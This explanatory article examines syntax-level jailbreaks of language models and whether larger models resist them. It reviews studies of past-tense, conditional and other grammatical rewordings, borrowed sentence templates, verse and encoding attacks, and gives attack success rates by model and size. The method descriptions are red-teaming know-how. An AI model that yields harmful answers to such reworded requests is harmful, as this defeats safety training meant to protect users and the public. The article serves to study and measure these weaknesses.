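# Syntax-level jailbreaks of language models and whether larger models resist them better

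## What a syntax-level jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. A syntax-level jailbreak changes the grammatical form of a request but little or none of its meaning. The attacker may turn a command into a question, put the question in the past tense, or use a sentence pattern that the model has seen mostly in harmless material. These changes require no programming and can be unintentional. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mood Matters* that people phrase the same question in many ways without trying to get around a safeguard.

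### How a model comes to refuse

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. OLMo-2, the open model family used in many of the experiments in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025), was trained on about 3 trillion tokens. Text on that scale includes unsafe material, and a model retains some of it. Pretraining gives the model knowledge and fluency but doesn't reward it for refusing requests.

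That comes with post-training, in which developers show the model example requests with suitable answers (supervised fine-tuning), then usually adjust it further towards answers that people prefer or scoring rules rate highly (reinforcement learning and related methods). Most of this material teaches the model to follow instructions. A smaller part pairs harmful requests with refusals, which can be very plain. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) fine-tuned one model with the single reply "Sorry, I can't help with that". According to Klerings and colleagues, safety examples are about a tenth of the public fine-tuning data of Tulu-3, another open model.

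Developers cannot list every wording of every harmful request, and a model trained on too many refusals starts to over-refuse, turning down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Refusal training therefore has to generalise from a few examples of each kind of harm. It often does. For example, Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite studies in which safety training in one language carried over to others. Syntax-level jailbreaks are cases where it fails to generalise to a new wording, even though most readers would consider the change trivial.

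One suspected reason is that the training examples are mostly commands, as Klerings and colleagues found in the open post-training datasets they examined. Another is "shallow safety alignment", a weakness in which the decision to refuse rests on the first few tokens of the answer. Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* describes research on this weakness. Shallow alignment is probably not the main cause, because most of the sensitivity to grammar remained when Klerings and colleagues tested a model whose training had corrected for shallowness.

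Commercial chatbots often have defences, such as safety filters, that are separate from the model's own trained refusals. After researchers reported that verse could defeat refusals, Helen King of Google DeepMind said the company was updating its safety filters "to look past the artistic nature of content", according to eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*. Such filters can block an attack that would have worked on the model alone, so an outsider who tests the product measures the model and its filters together.

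### One request in eight grammatical forms

Syntax is the arrangement of words into phrases and sentences. Surface form is a wider term that covers everything about how a request is worded, as opposed to what it asks for. The table shows one harmless request in each of the eight grammatical forms that Klerings and colleagues compare.

| Form | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Imperative | Describe how to repair a bicycle tyre. | Nothing: this is the usual form of a prompt |
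| Declarative | I would like to know how to repair a bicycle tyre. | A statement replaces the command |
| Interrogative, present tense | How do people repair a bicycle tyre? | A question replaces the command |
| Interrogative, past tense | How did people repair a bicycle tyre? | Question, and the action lies in the past |
| Interrogative, future tense | How will people repair a bicycle tyre? | Question, and the action lies in the future |
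| Interrogative, passive voice | How is a bicycle tyre repaired? | Question, and the person doing the repair disappears |
| Conditional | If someone wanted to repair a bicycle tyre, how would they do it? | The action becomes a supposition |
| Nominalised | A description of the procedure for the repair of a bicycle tyre. | A noun ("repair") replaces the verb |

Grammatical mood is whether a sentence commands, asks, states or supposes. The past-tense question in the table differs from the original command in both mood and tense, so the comparison also needs the plain present-tense question. If asking instead of commanding already makes a model less likely to refuse, the past tense cannot explain the whole effect.

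Meaning shifts slightly from row to row. "Describe how to repair a bicycle tyre" asks for instructions, whereas "How did people repair a bicycle tyre?" could come from a historian. Linguists would expect some drift. *HarmPot* (2024), a scheme for annotating harmful social media text, quotes a definition of mood as a "grammatical reflection of the speaker's purpose in speaking", and notes that certain speech acts tend to go with certain sentence types in any language. Shaib and colleagues concede in a footnote that syntax and meaning are hard to separate completely. In practice, researchers check for drift by looking at the answer. If the past-tense question produces the same usable instructions as the command would have, the shift in meaning was too small to matter for safety.

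### "Syntax hacking" and its relatives

"Syntax hacking" is a journalist's label, which Ars Technica used in December 2025 when it covered the paper by Shaib and colleagues at MIT, Northeastern University and Meta. The researchers' own phrase, "syntactic-domain spurious correlations", describes the mechanism better.

The mechanism starts with the syntactic template, a frequently repeated sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the sequence adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A model that has seen this sequence mostly in questions about countries may learn to answer from the sequence instead of the words. Shaib and colleagues give the example of "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence but no meaning, and a model still answered "France". This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data without being the reason for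 it.

An attacker can use the same habit to get around refusals. Zewe explains in MIT News that the attacker phrases a harmful question with a template the model associates with a "safe" dataset, one that contains nothing harmful. The model has never needed to refuse questions in that template, and in the experiments it refused much less often.

Borrowing a harmless sentence pattern is one of four kinds of attack on surface form that come up in this literature. The other three are:

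- recasting the grammar of the request, as in the table above, with the past-tense question as the best-known case;
- changing its style, for instance by putting it into verse or surrounding it with flattery;
- encoding it in a code-like format, such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, or leetspeak, which swaps letters for digits that look like them.

Attacks that use borrowed patterns or recast grammar are syntactic in the strict sense, though the fit is imperfect. In their largest test, Shaib and colleagues added the borrowed pattern to the start or end of the harmful request without changing the request itself. This still counts as a syntax-level attack because the attacker manipulates a sequence of parts of speech.

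Style attacks are related to syntax-level jailbreaks but distinct from them. *Who needs coding?* (Hurley, 2025) reports on a test of 25 models in which harmful prompts rewritten as verse succeeded 62% of the time. The researchers withheld the real poems and released a harmless one about a baker's oven, which asks for the method "that shapes a cake whose layers intertwine". A poem like that changes the grammar, but it also adds metaphor and removes the plain words that a model has learned to treat as warnings. When it succeeds, it is unclear which of these changes was responsible. The templates in *Say It Differently* (2025) keep the request word for word and surround it with polite, compassionate or mournful sentences, which change the tone but not the grammar of the request.

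Encoding is even further from a syntax-level jailbreak, because it changes only the spelling of a request and leaves the grammar intact. The model also has to decode the message before it can answer, which a change of tense doesn't require. A weak model may be safe from an encoded request simply because it can't read it.

Many well-known jailbreaks do not depend on grammatical form. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* reports research suggesting that persuasion tactics that influence people may also influence models. Hurley describes a researcher who obtained a recipe for data-stealing malware by telling a long story about an invented world. These attacks give the model a reason or a fiction, and they would still work if the grammar changed.

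Andriushchenko and Flammarion draw on earlier work that divides jailbreaks into two kinds. Some set a model's goals against each other, typically helpfulness against safety. Others exploit "mismatched generalization", in which the model understands a kind of input that its refusal training didn't cover. Past-tense questions and encoded requests are both of the second kind. The distinction is relevant to model size because the more kinds of input a model understands, the more its refusal training has to cover.

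### Attack success rate

Measuring an attack takes a list of harmful requests, a target model and a judge, which is the model or rule that decides whether an answer counts as harmful compliance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion write the attacker's task as finding a prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), R) = YES

where R is the original harmful request and LLM(P) is the model's answer to P. The judge compares the answer with R. A past-tense question that draws a harmless paragraph of history is therefore a failed attack, even though the model did not refuse.

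The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. It means little without the rate for the same requests asked directly, because some models give harmful answers to a fair number of those without any attack.

Models pick their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next try. ASR@k accounts for this by measuring the share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. This share cannot fall as k grows. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the attacker would succeed on 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of requests within ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests stay hard however often the attacker tries. The past-tense attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 57% of requests after one attempt and 88% after twenty, whereas independent attempts with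 a 57% chance each would have reached nearly 100%.

The k in ASR@k can also count different things. Klerings and colleagues use one fixed wording of a request in each grammatical form and sample ten answers to it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion make up to twenty attempts, each with a newly generated rewording. Their percentages would not be directly comparable even if the judges agreed, although both teams start from the same benchmark of 100 harmful requests.

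### What "larger" can mean

Model size strictly means the number of parameters, the values in the network that training adjusts. People also call a model "larger" when they mean that it is more capable (better at tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding) or that it belongs to a newer generation, with a later release date and a different training recipe.

Larger models tend to be newer and more capable, but not always. A recent model often outscores an older, larger one, and two models of equal size can differ widely in capability if one had better data or longer training. Safety training also changes between generations, so a newer model may refuse more reliably for reasons unrelated to its size.

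How well a comparison isolates the effect of size depends on what else varies. Shaib and colleagues came close to a clean test by fine-tuning OLMo-2 models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on the same data. Klerings and colleagues compared a smaller model with a larger one within each of eight families, up to 70 billion parameters. This is also a reasonable test, except that their Llama pair, an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, differs in release as well as size. The past-tense study compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o, which differ in generation and capability. OpenAI has not published parameter counts for either model, so this comparison can't support a firm conclusion about size.

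There are three views on whether larger models resist syntax-level jailbreaks better. One is that size does not help, because the fault lies in the training data and a larger model learns the same accidental link between grammatical form and refusal. Another is that size helps, because larger models interpret requests more accurately and so recognise a harmful one in unfamiliar wording. The third is that greater capability can make these jailbreaks worse, because a more capable model can follow disguised or unusual requests that a weaker one would misinterpret, and can give a more useful answer once it complies.

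## The case that size does not help: sentence patterns tied to topics

The main evidence that size does not help comes from *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib et al., NeurIPS 2025). Most of the paper is about wrong answers to harmless questions. The researchers attribute these errors to links the models learned between sentence patterns and subject areas.

The researchers compared different sizes of the same model only in their first experiment, which involved no harmful requests. Jailbreaks appear only in a case study near the end of the paper. The researchers therefore tested whether size affects how much a model relies on sentence patterns, but not whether it affects refusals.

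### Stock patterns in training data

The idea of a syntactic template comes from earlier work on repetitive writing. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) labelled every word in a body of text with its part of speech and searched for recurring sequences of four to eight labels. When they asked a range of models to summarise film reviews, about 95% of the summaries contained at least one common six-label sequence, compared with 46% of human-written summaries. Most of these patterns came from pretraining. About three quarters of the common sequences that OLMo-7B produced were also among the most common in a sample of its pretraining data, compared with about a third of randomly chosen sequences.

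In the same study's film summaries, the number of templates per word rose with size for Llama-2, from 0.047 at 7 billion parameters to 0.060 at 13 billion and 0.123 at 70 billion. It fell with size for another model family, Alpaca, and on news summaries it was almost the same for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models. Larger models were therefore not reliably less repetitive. But a model can write in stock patterns without relying on them to understand a question, so these figures are weak evidence about jailbreaks.

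The 2025 paper is about that need. Shaib and colleagues describe each training example by its domain d (the subject area, such as geography or cuisine), its template t and its entities e (the things it mentions, such as Paris and France). A template τ is spuriously predictive in a domain when it is much more frequent there than in the dataset as a whole:

P(τ | d) ≫ P(τ)

Suppose 30% of geography questions follow a certain sentence pattern but only 1% of all questions do. A model can then predict from the pattern that the subject is geography, without using the content words. The prediction is usually right in training, so training reinforces it. It is wrong when someone uses the same pattern to ask about food.

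This definition describes only the data. Finding out whether a model depends on the link requires two kinds of test. An in-domain test pairs a template with the subject area in which the model learned it, and a cross-domain test pairs it with a different subject area. A model that depends on the link should do well in-domain and badly cross-domain.

### Five versions of one question

Shaib and colleagues wrote five versions of each prompt to separate the sequence of parts of speech from the words and their meaning, because a wrong answer alone does not show what caused it.

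| Setting | Example | Part-of-speech sequence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Original | Original |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Kept | Kept |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Kept | Broken |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Kept | Destroyed |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Changed | Kept |

"France" is the right answer to the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions. The antonym and disfluent versions have no right answer, so a model that still replies "France" must be responding to something other than the meaning of the sentence. It might be responding to the syntax, or it might have memorised that Paris goes with France and give that answer whatever the question.

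The cross-domain test separates these explanations. A model that had memorised the pair would go on answering "France" when Paris appeared in a template from another subject area, whereas a model that relied on the template would stop. The researchers combine the results into a score for each domain, which they call its risk:

R(d) = E[ M(e | p⁺) + M(e | p⁻) ]

M(e | p) is the probability that the model gives the expected entity, here France, in reply to prompt p. p⁺ is a prompt that keeps the meaning (exact or synonym), and p⁻ is one that breaks it (antonym or disfluent). E is the average over the examples in the domain.

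In an ideal case, a model that understood every sentence would score 1 + 0 = 1 both in-domain and cross-domain. One that had memorised the pair would score 2 in both, and one that relied entirely on the template would score 2 in-domain and 0 cross-domain. Shaib and colleagues diagnose reliance on syntax when a model is accurate on the prompts that keep the meaning and its score differs greatly between the in-domain and cross-domain tests.

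A model might also show a large gap between in-domain and cross-domain scores because it ties particular words, rather than parts of speech, to a domain. Such a model would score about 1 in-domain and 0 cross-domain. The researchers treat this as a different fault and distinguish it by the in-domain antonym and disfluent results, which should be high only if the model has learned the syntax. Those two settings are therefore the best evidence on whether the problem is syntactic.

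### The same training at three sizes

For the controlled experiment, the researchers took pairs of related entities from TRex, a collection of facts based on Wikipedia. They grouped the pairs by type of fact, such as a place's country, a person's occupation or a book's author, and gave each type its own template. The wording was deliberately neutral. The template for countries, "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", contains no word like "located" that would reveal the topic.

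The resulting dataset had 21,606 training examples, covering 10,225 subjects and 17 kinds of fact. The researchers fine-tuned the 1, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo-2 on it, with three passes through the data. They then tested each model in-domain and cross-domain. In a cross-domain test, for example, they put a place and its country into the template for genres.

The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned models, with the in-domain figure first and the cross-domain figure after the arrow.

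| Setting | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

With the exact wording, every model did well in-domain and lost roughly half its accuracy cross-domain. The 7B model lost the least (0.41) and the 13B model the most (0.54), so the loss did not shrink steadily with size. The base models, which had no instruction tuning, had similar losses of 0.56, 0.45 and 0.57. The average loss over all six models is 0.51, which matches the figure in the paper's abstract.

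In-domain accuracy on paraphrases rose from 0.53 at 1B to 0.75 at 7B and 0.84 at 13B, so the larger models were much better at recognising a familiar kind of fact in a new sentence. But the cross-domain loss also grew, from 0.09 to 0.12 to 0.34. This is partly because a model with higher in-domain accuracy has more accuracy to lose, and the 13B model still did slightly better cross-domain than the 1B model. Between 7B and 13B, however, cross-domain accuracy itself fell from 0.63 to 0.50. The base models scored 0.55 cross-domain at both sizes, so their loss grew only because in-domain accuracy improved.

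Shaib and colleagues conclude that "Neither model size nor instruction tuning mitigates this syntax reliance." That is a fair reading of the exact and synonym results for this training set and range of sizes.

It is less clear that the models relied on syntax. The disfluent sentences keep the part-of-speech sequence intact, so a model that had learned the sequence should have completed them nearly as well as the others. None of the six models, base or instruction-tuned, had in-domain accuracy above 0.28 on them, and the two 13B models scored lowest. The researchers suggest that the models had overfitted to well-formed sentences. The famous reply of "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not typical of this experiment. Zewe's statement in MIT News that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense fits the antonym results better than the disfluent ones.

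The antonym sentences are a milder test than they look. The country template becomes "X is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with Y". Lacking a detachment roughly means having an association, so the two reversals nearly cancel out. The sentence also keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" in their original places, whereas the disfluent version, "X operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under Y", keeps only "to". The models may have learned these small connecting words at least as much as the sequence of parts of speech.

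The cross-domain answers may also not all have been mistakes. For the test sentence "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", the expected answer was "Spain", but the 7B model answered "province". The template came from the part of the dataset about what type of thing something is, and nothing in the sentence indicates that the answer should be a country. Because the wording is neutral, the template is the main clue to which fact is wanted, and the model used it much as it had been trained to.

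This makes the correlation look less spurious, but it supports the claim that larger models do not resist these attacks better. If relying on the template helps a model predict its training data, making the model larger does not remove that benefit.

In the experiment, each kind of fact had only one template, so the models never saw a topic paired with a different template. Real text contains many geography questions in unusual forms, and many other questions in forms typical of geography. A larger model might make better use of those exceptions. The experiment cannot rule this out because it excluded them, and its largest model had only 13 billion parameters.

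### Models with ordinary training

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same fault in finished models using four tasks from FlanV2, a collection of tasks written in fixed templates that is part of OLMo-2's fine-tuning data. The tasks were judging whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral (Sentiment140), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (E-SNLI), summarising news (Newsroom) and a common-sense task (Sensemaking). Besides OLMo-2-7B, they tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on all four tasks, and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick on the sentiment and E-SNLI tasks.

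The synonym results are the easiest to compare because these prompts keep both syntax and meaning. In-domain accuracy is again shown before the arrow and cross-domain accuracy after it.

| Task | OLMo-2-7B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment140 | 0.85 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.69 → 0.36 |
| E-SNLI | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.44 → 0.21 |
| Newsroom | 0.53 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.30 | 0.81 → 0.38 |
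| Sensemaking | 0.33 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.57 | 0.80 → 0.64 |

GPT-4o lost less accuracy than GPT-4o-mini on three of these tasks but far more on Newsroom. The other settings are just as mixed. On sentiment, antonym prompts lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.36 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.06. Across the four tasks and four settings, GPT-4o had the better result in eight comparisons and GPT-4o-mini in seven, with one tie, so these tests do not show an advantage for the larger model.

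These scores might not be precise enough to show a modest effect of model size. Shaib and colleagues give no sample sizes for them, but they look like scores from a very small sample. GPT-4o-mini's four in-domain sentiment scores (1.00, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.88) are all multiples of one eighth after rounding, and its cross-domain scores (0.44 three times and 0.67) are all multiples of one ninth. If each score comes from only eight or nine prompts, one different answer would change it by more than 0.1.

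Llama-4-Maverick doesn't fit the theory neatly. The researchers list it in the abstract among the models that show the syntactic fault, but in the results they attribute its behaviour on E-SNLI to memorised entities, because no score there changed by more than 0.04 between the in-domain and cross-domain tests. On sentiment, its accuracy was much lower cross-domain for antonym and disfluent prompts, no lower for synonyms and higher for paraphrases.

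A more basic objection concerns how the researchers decide what counts as in-domain. They cannot see exactly which combinations of template and content were in a finished model's training data, so they infer them from the model's correct answers. If a model labels a tweet correctly with templates 1, 2 and 4 but not with 3 and 5, they treat the first group as in-domain for that tweet and the second as cross-domain. They then test synonyms, antonyms and the other variations within each group.

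This method is partly circular, because part of the synonym loss is built into it. A model with no special reliance on syntax could do badly on templates 3 and 5 because their wording is unclear. It would probably do badly on close synonyms of them too, so its accuracy would be lower in the group labelled cross-domain, and the result would look like reliance on syntax. The antonym and disfluent results are more informative, and for GPT-4o-mini on sentiment the cross-domain disfluent score was higher than the in-domain one.

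The method also makes it harder to compare models of different sizes. The researchers exclude any item that a model gets right with every template, because such an item has no cross-domain group. A more capable model may get more items right every time, and its score would then depend on the harder items that remain. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could easily have been scored on different items. The controlled experiment with OLMo-2 avoids both problems, because the researchers assigned templates to domains in advance.

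Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. Without that confirmation, the models' poor cross-domain performance cannot be traced to a link between sentence patterns and topics learned from the dataset. Zewe's statement that "even the most powerful LLMs can make this mistake" is therefore more confident than the evidence supports.

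### Borrowed patterns and refusals

The case study on refusals starts with a request for help to "bomb an interview", slang for doing very badly in one. In OLMo-2's safety training data, the example reply to this fairly harmless request is a refusal. The request's opening pattern appears 87 times in the part of that data that teaches refusals. The researchers then borrowed a different pattern, which appears 54 times in chain-of-thought data. That data consists of examples in which a model writes out its reasoning, and it contains no refusals.

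OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused the request when it followed a sentence pattern the model associated with refusals. It answered when the request used the chain-of-thought pattern, either in its exact wording or with synonyms, but refused again when the pattern was filled with antonyms.

The paper is inconsistent about which closed model also answered. The abstract, including the version on the NeurIPS site, names GPT-4o, but the introduction and the case study name GPT-4o-mini. The detailed account is more reliable, so the paper has no refusal result for the full GPT-4o. The evidence on GPT-4o-mini is also thin. It answered a question about failing an interview, but the researchers acknowledge that this may only mean its refusal policy is more fine-grained.

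The larger test used 1,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of safety prompts that also supplied some of OLMo-2's training data. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused about 40% of them as written. The researchers then added a chain-of-thought or mathematics pattern before or after each request, in all five versions. The table gives the share of requests the model refused.

| Version of the pattern | Chain-of-thought, before | Chain-of-thought, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
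|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonym | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| Antonym | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Disfluent | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| Paraphrase | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |

The most striking result is the fall from 40% to 2.5% when the exact chain-of-thought pattern came before the harmful request, even though the request itself was unchanged.

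The synonym version, however, reduced refusals only to 35.7%, even though it has the same sequence of parts of speech and nearly the same meaning. When it was placed after the request, refusals fell to 38.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. If the sequence caused most of the drop, the exact and synonym versions should have had similar effects. Most of the exact version's large drop must come from its particular words, which may have appeared many times in the model's training data.

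The paraphrase result supports the same conclusion. The paraphrase changes the syntax but keeps the meaning, and using it as a prefix lowered refusals to 34.9%, almost exactly the same rate as with the synonym version. Keeping the original syntax made no visible difference in this test.

The best evidence for a syntactic effect is that a disfluent prefix, a meaningless string of words with its parts of speech in the right order, reduced refusals to 21.5%. But any odd text in front of a request might reduce refusals. To show that the order mattered, the researchers would have needed to compare the prefix with equally meaningless text in a different order, and they report no such comparison. Placing the same text after the request raised refusals to 54.9%.

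The chain-of-thought pattern also gives the model a different task, and the harmful request becomes part of the material for it. A model might comply because it is following the instructions for that task, which would make the attack closer to jailbreaks that set a model's goals against each other. The case study does not separate this effect from that of sentence structure.

The mathematics results are a problem for the proposed mechanism. Mathematics exercises are as harmless as reasoning exercises, so on this theory their sentence patterns should also have reduced refusals. Instead, the exact wording raised the refusal rate to 48.1% when placed before the request and 65.2% when placed after it. (The summary line of the researchers' table marks both increases as decreases.) Of the ten mathematics combinations, only the synonym and antonym prefixes lowered the rate. The theory does not explain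 why some harmless patterns reduce refusals and others do not.

A refusal rate of 2.5% also does not mean that the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time, because a model that does not refuse may give a confused answer or do the added exercise instead. Shaib and colleagues print several harmful answers, so at least some of the attacks succeeded fully, but they do not report how many of the 1,000 did. The model was not well defended even without the attack, since it failed to refuse 60% of the original requests.

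For the question of size, the most important limitation is that this test used a single 7B model. The researchers used OLMo-2 at 1B and 13B in the controlled experiment but report no such refusal test on those models. The inference from the first experiment to jailbreaks is plausible, because a model that ties sentence patterns to topics might well tie them to refusals too. Refusal rates for all three sizes would make that inference much stronger.

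The researchers also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and models trained on chain-of-thought outputs. Such models might detect an unfamiliar request within a familiar pattern. But the pattern that worked best came from chain-of-thought data, so more training of that kind could make it even more familiar. Zewe notes that the team hopes to study reasoning models.

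The team has not tested a remedy either. It recommends more varied sentence patterns within each subject area of the training data, which follows from its diagnosis. If the data cause the link between sentence patterns and topics, adding parameters will not remove it, but changing the data might. Klerings and colleagues, who consider this study the earlier work most similar to their own, tested that idea more directly by changing the grammatical forms in the safety data.

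## The case that size does not help: refusals tied to grammatical form

Shaib and colleagues tested refusals on a single 7B model and left the harmful requests unchanged. Research on grammatical form changes the requests themselves and compares refusals across model sizes, so it is more direct evidence on whether size helps.

### The past-tense attack

This research began in July 2024, when Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported that many models would answer a harmful request once it became a question about the past. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark covering ten categories of harm, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one twenty times as a past-tense question. They sent the rewordings to eight models, then did the same with the future tense. The table gives the attack success rates according to GPT-4, their main judge, with ASR@20 for the two reworded forms.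 (Two other judges gave mostly lower rates.)

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude-3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The attack success rate rose most on GPT-4o, from 1% to 88%. The past tense worked better than the future tense on every model, though by only 4 points on R2D2. R2D2 is a research model trained to resist the nonsense strings that some attackers attach to requests. That training did not protect it against changes of tense, since it had the highest attack success rates in the study.

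None of these comparisons favours larger models, but none isolates size either. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though it was much better at resisting nonsense strings optimised on another model, which worked on 1% of requests with GPT-4o and 47% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are a closer match because they belong to the same generation, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that OpenAI used the same safety training for both. Past-tense requests succeeded 88% of the time with GPT-4o and 83% with GPT-4o mini, a difference too small to be meaningful with 100 requests. In the future tense, GPT-4o did clearly worse than GPT-4o mini.

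Llama-3 8B looks like the most robust of the eight models, but the researchers gave it a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) that stresses safety. They left the other seven with their default prompts.

The attack almost always succeeded on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm. It was weaker on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, probably because those requests contain words that can trigger a refusal by themselves. It was also less effective on very specific tasks, such as writing a poem that glorifies a particular event.

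Andriushchenko and Flammarion's main explanation is that past-tense requests differ too much from the refusal examples in training. They also suggest that refusals carry over between languages but not between tenses because a model represents the same idea similarly in each language but has to represent past and present differently. Their fine-tuning experiment supports the first explanation, since adding past-tense refusals almost eliminated the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They did not examine any model's internal representations, so the second explanation is a hypothesis.

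They also offer two possible reasons for the weaker future-tense results. Models may treat questions about history as more innocent than questions about plans, or the training data may contain more refusals of future and hypothetical requests. Later results count against the claim about hypothetical requests, because the conditional, which is hypothetical by definition, was the most effective form.

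### Eight grammatical forms and sixteen models

In August 2026 Klerings and colleagues used the eight forms shown in the bicycle-tyre table to separate the effect of mood from that of tense. They found that turning a command into a present-tense question made models easier to jailbreak, and that the past tense had an additional effect.

Their clearest breakdown by grammatical form is for Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google that they chose to study in detail. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful requests the model complied with when it answered each one once.

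| Form | Harmful answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Imperative | 0 |
| Declarative | 2 |
| Interrogative, passive voice | 10 |
| Interrogative, present tense | 11 |
| Interrogative, future tense | 12 |
| Interrogative, past tense | 17 |
| Nominalised | 21 |
| Conditional | 24 |

On this model, the past-tense attack gained 17 points, of which 11 came from asking instead of commanding and only 6 from the past tense itself. The nominalised and conditional forms were both more effective than the past tense, which had attracted much attention.

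The main test covered sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two from each of eight families. A 70B Llama model wrote the variants, and the researchers checked samples by hand. The judge was WildGuard, an open model that classifies harmful requests and answers. It agreed with the researchers on 92% of 120 answers. In nearly all the disagreements, it recorded a refusal where they saw compliance, so the success rates may be slightly too low.

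Klerings and colleagues summarise each model by the distance between the command and its worst form:

gap = max ASR@10 over the other seven forms − ASR@10 for the imperative

All sixteen models had a gap, and the conditional was the worst form for each. The gap ranged from 15 points for the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu-3 70B to 71 points for Apertus 8B, from a Swiss project. Taking the maximum of seven noisy figures would normally exaggerate the result, but this is a minor concern here because the same form was worst for every model.

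The next table lists the pairs. The study's text gives exact gaps for only a few models, and a chart shows the rest.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Same version? | Did the gap grow with size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 9B (25 points) | 27B (over 25 points) | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-3 | 12B | 27B | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 7B | 67B | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7B | 32B | Yes | No |
| Apertus | 8B (71 points) | 70B | Yes | No |
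| Llama | 3.1, 8B | 3.3, 70B | No | No |
| Olmo-3 | 3, 7B | 3.1, 32B | No | No |
| Tulu-3 | 3.1, 8B | 3, 70B (15 points) | No | No |

Klerings and colleagues conclude that more parameters do not simply overcome the problem. They are right, since even the best large model did 15 points worse on conditional requests than on commands. But they name only three families in which this gap grew with size. In the other five it shrank or stayed the same, which at first sight suggests that size helps more often than it hurts.

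However, three of those five pairs differ in version as well as size. In the Llama and Olmo-3 pairs, the larger model is also the newer version, so better training could explain why its gap was no wider. In the Tulu-3 pair, the smaller model is newer. The gap grew with size in three of the five pairs whose models share a version. Five pairs are too few to establish a trend in either direction, and 100 requests are too few to measure small differences between models' gaps.

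The apparent effect of size can depend heavily on which models are compared, as the Gemma-2 family shows. The gap was 60 points for the 2B model, which was not one of the sixteen, fell to 25 points at 9B, and rose again at 27B. A study that compared only the 2B and 9B models would have found that size helps a great deal.

The researchers suggest that Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and DeepSeek models become "more susceptible to memorizing surface patterns with scale", but they did not test this. A wider gap between grammatical forms also need not mean a more dangerous model. Suppose a small model gives harmful answers to 40% of commands and 80% of conditional requests, while a large one does so for 5% and 60%. The large model is safer on both forms, but its gap is 55 points instead of 40.

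The test also covers only English requests and open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger commercial models. They also may not apply to other changes in surface form. In *Say It Differently*, for instance, rewordings in an emotional tone mostly became less effective as Qwen-2.5 models grew from 0.5B to 72B, but worked better on a 70B Llama model than on an 8B one.

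### Whether the model still detects harm

A model might answer a harmful conditional request because the unusual form obscures the harm, or it might detect the harm and answer anyway. In the first case, a larger model that interprets sentences better should have an advantage. Better interpretation helps less if a 7B model already detects the harm.

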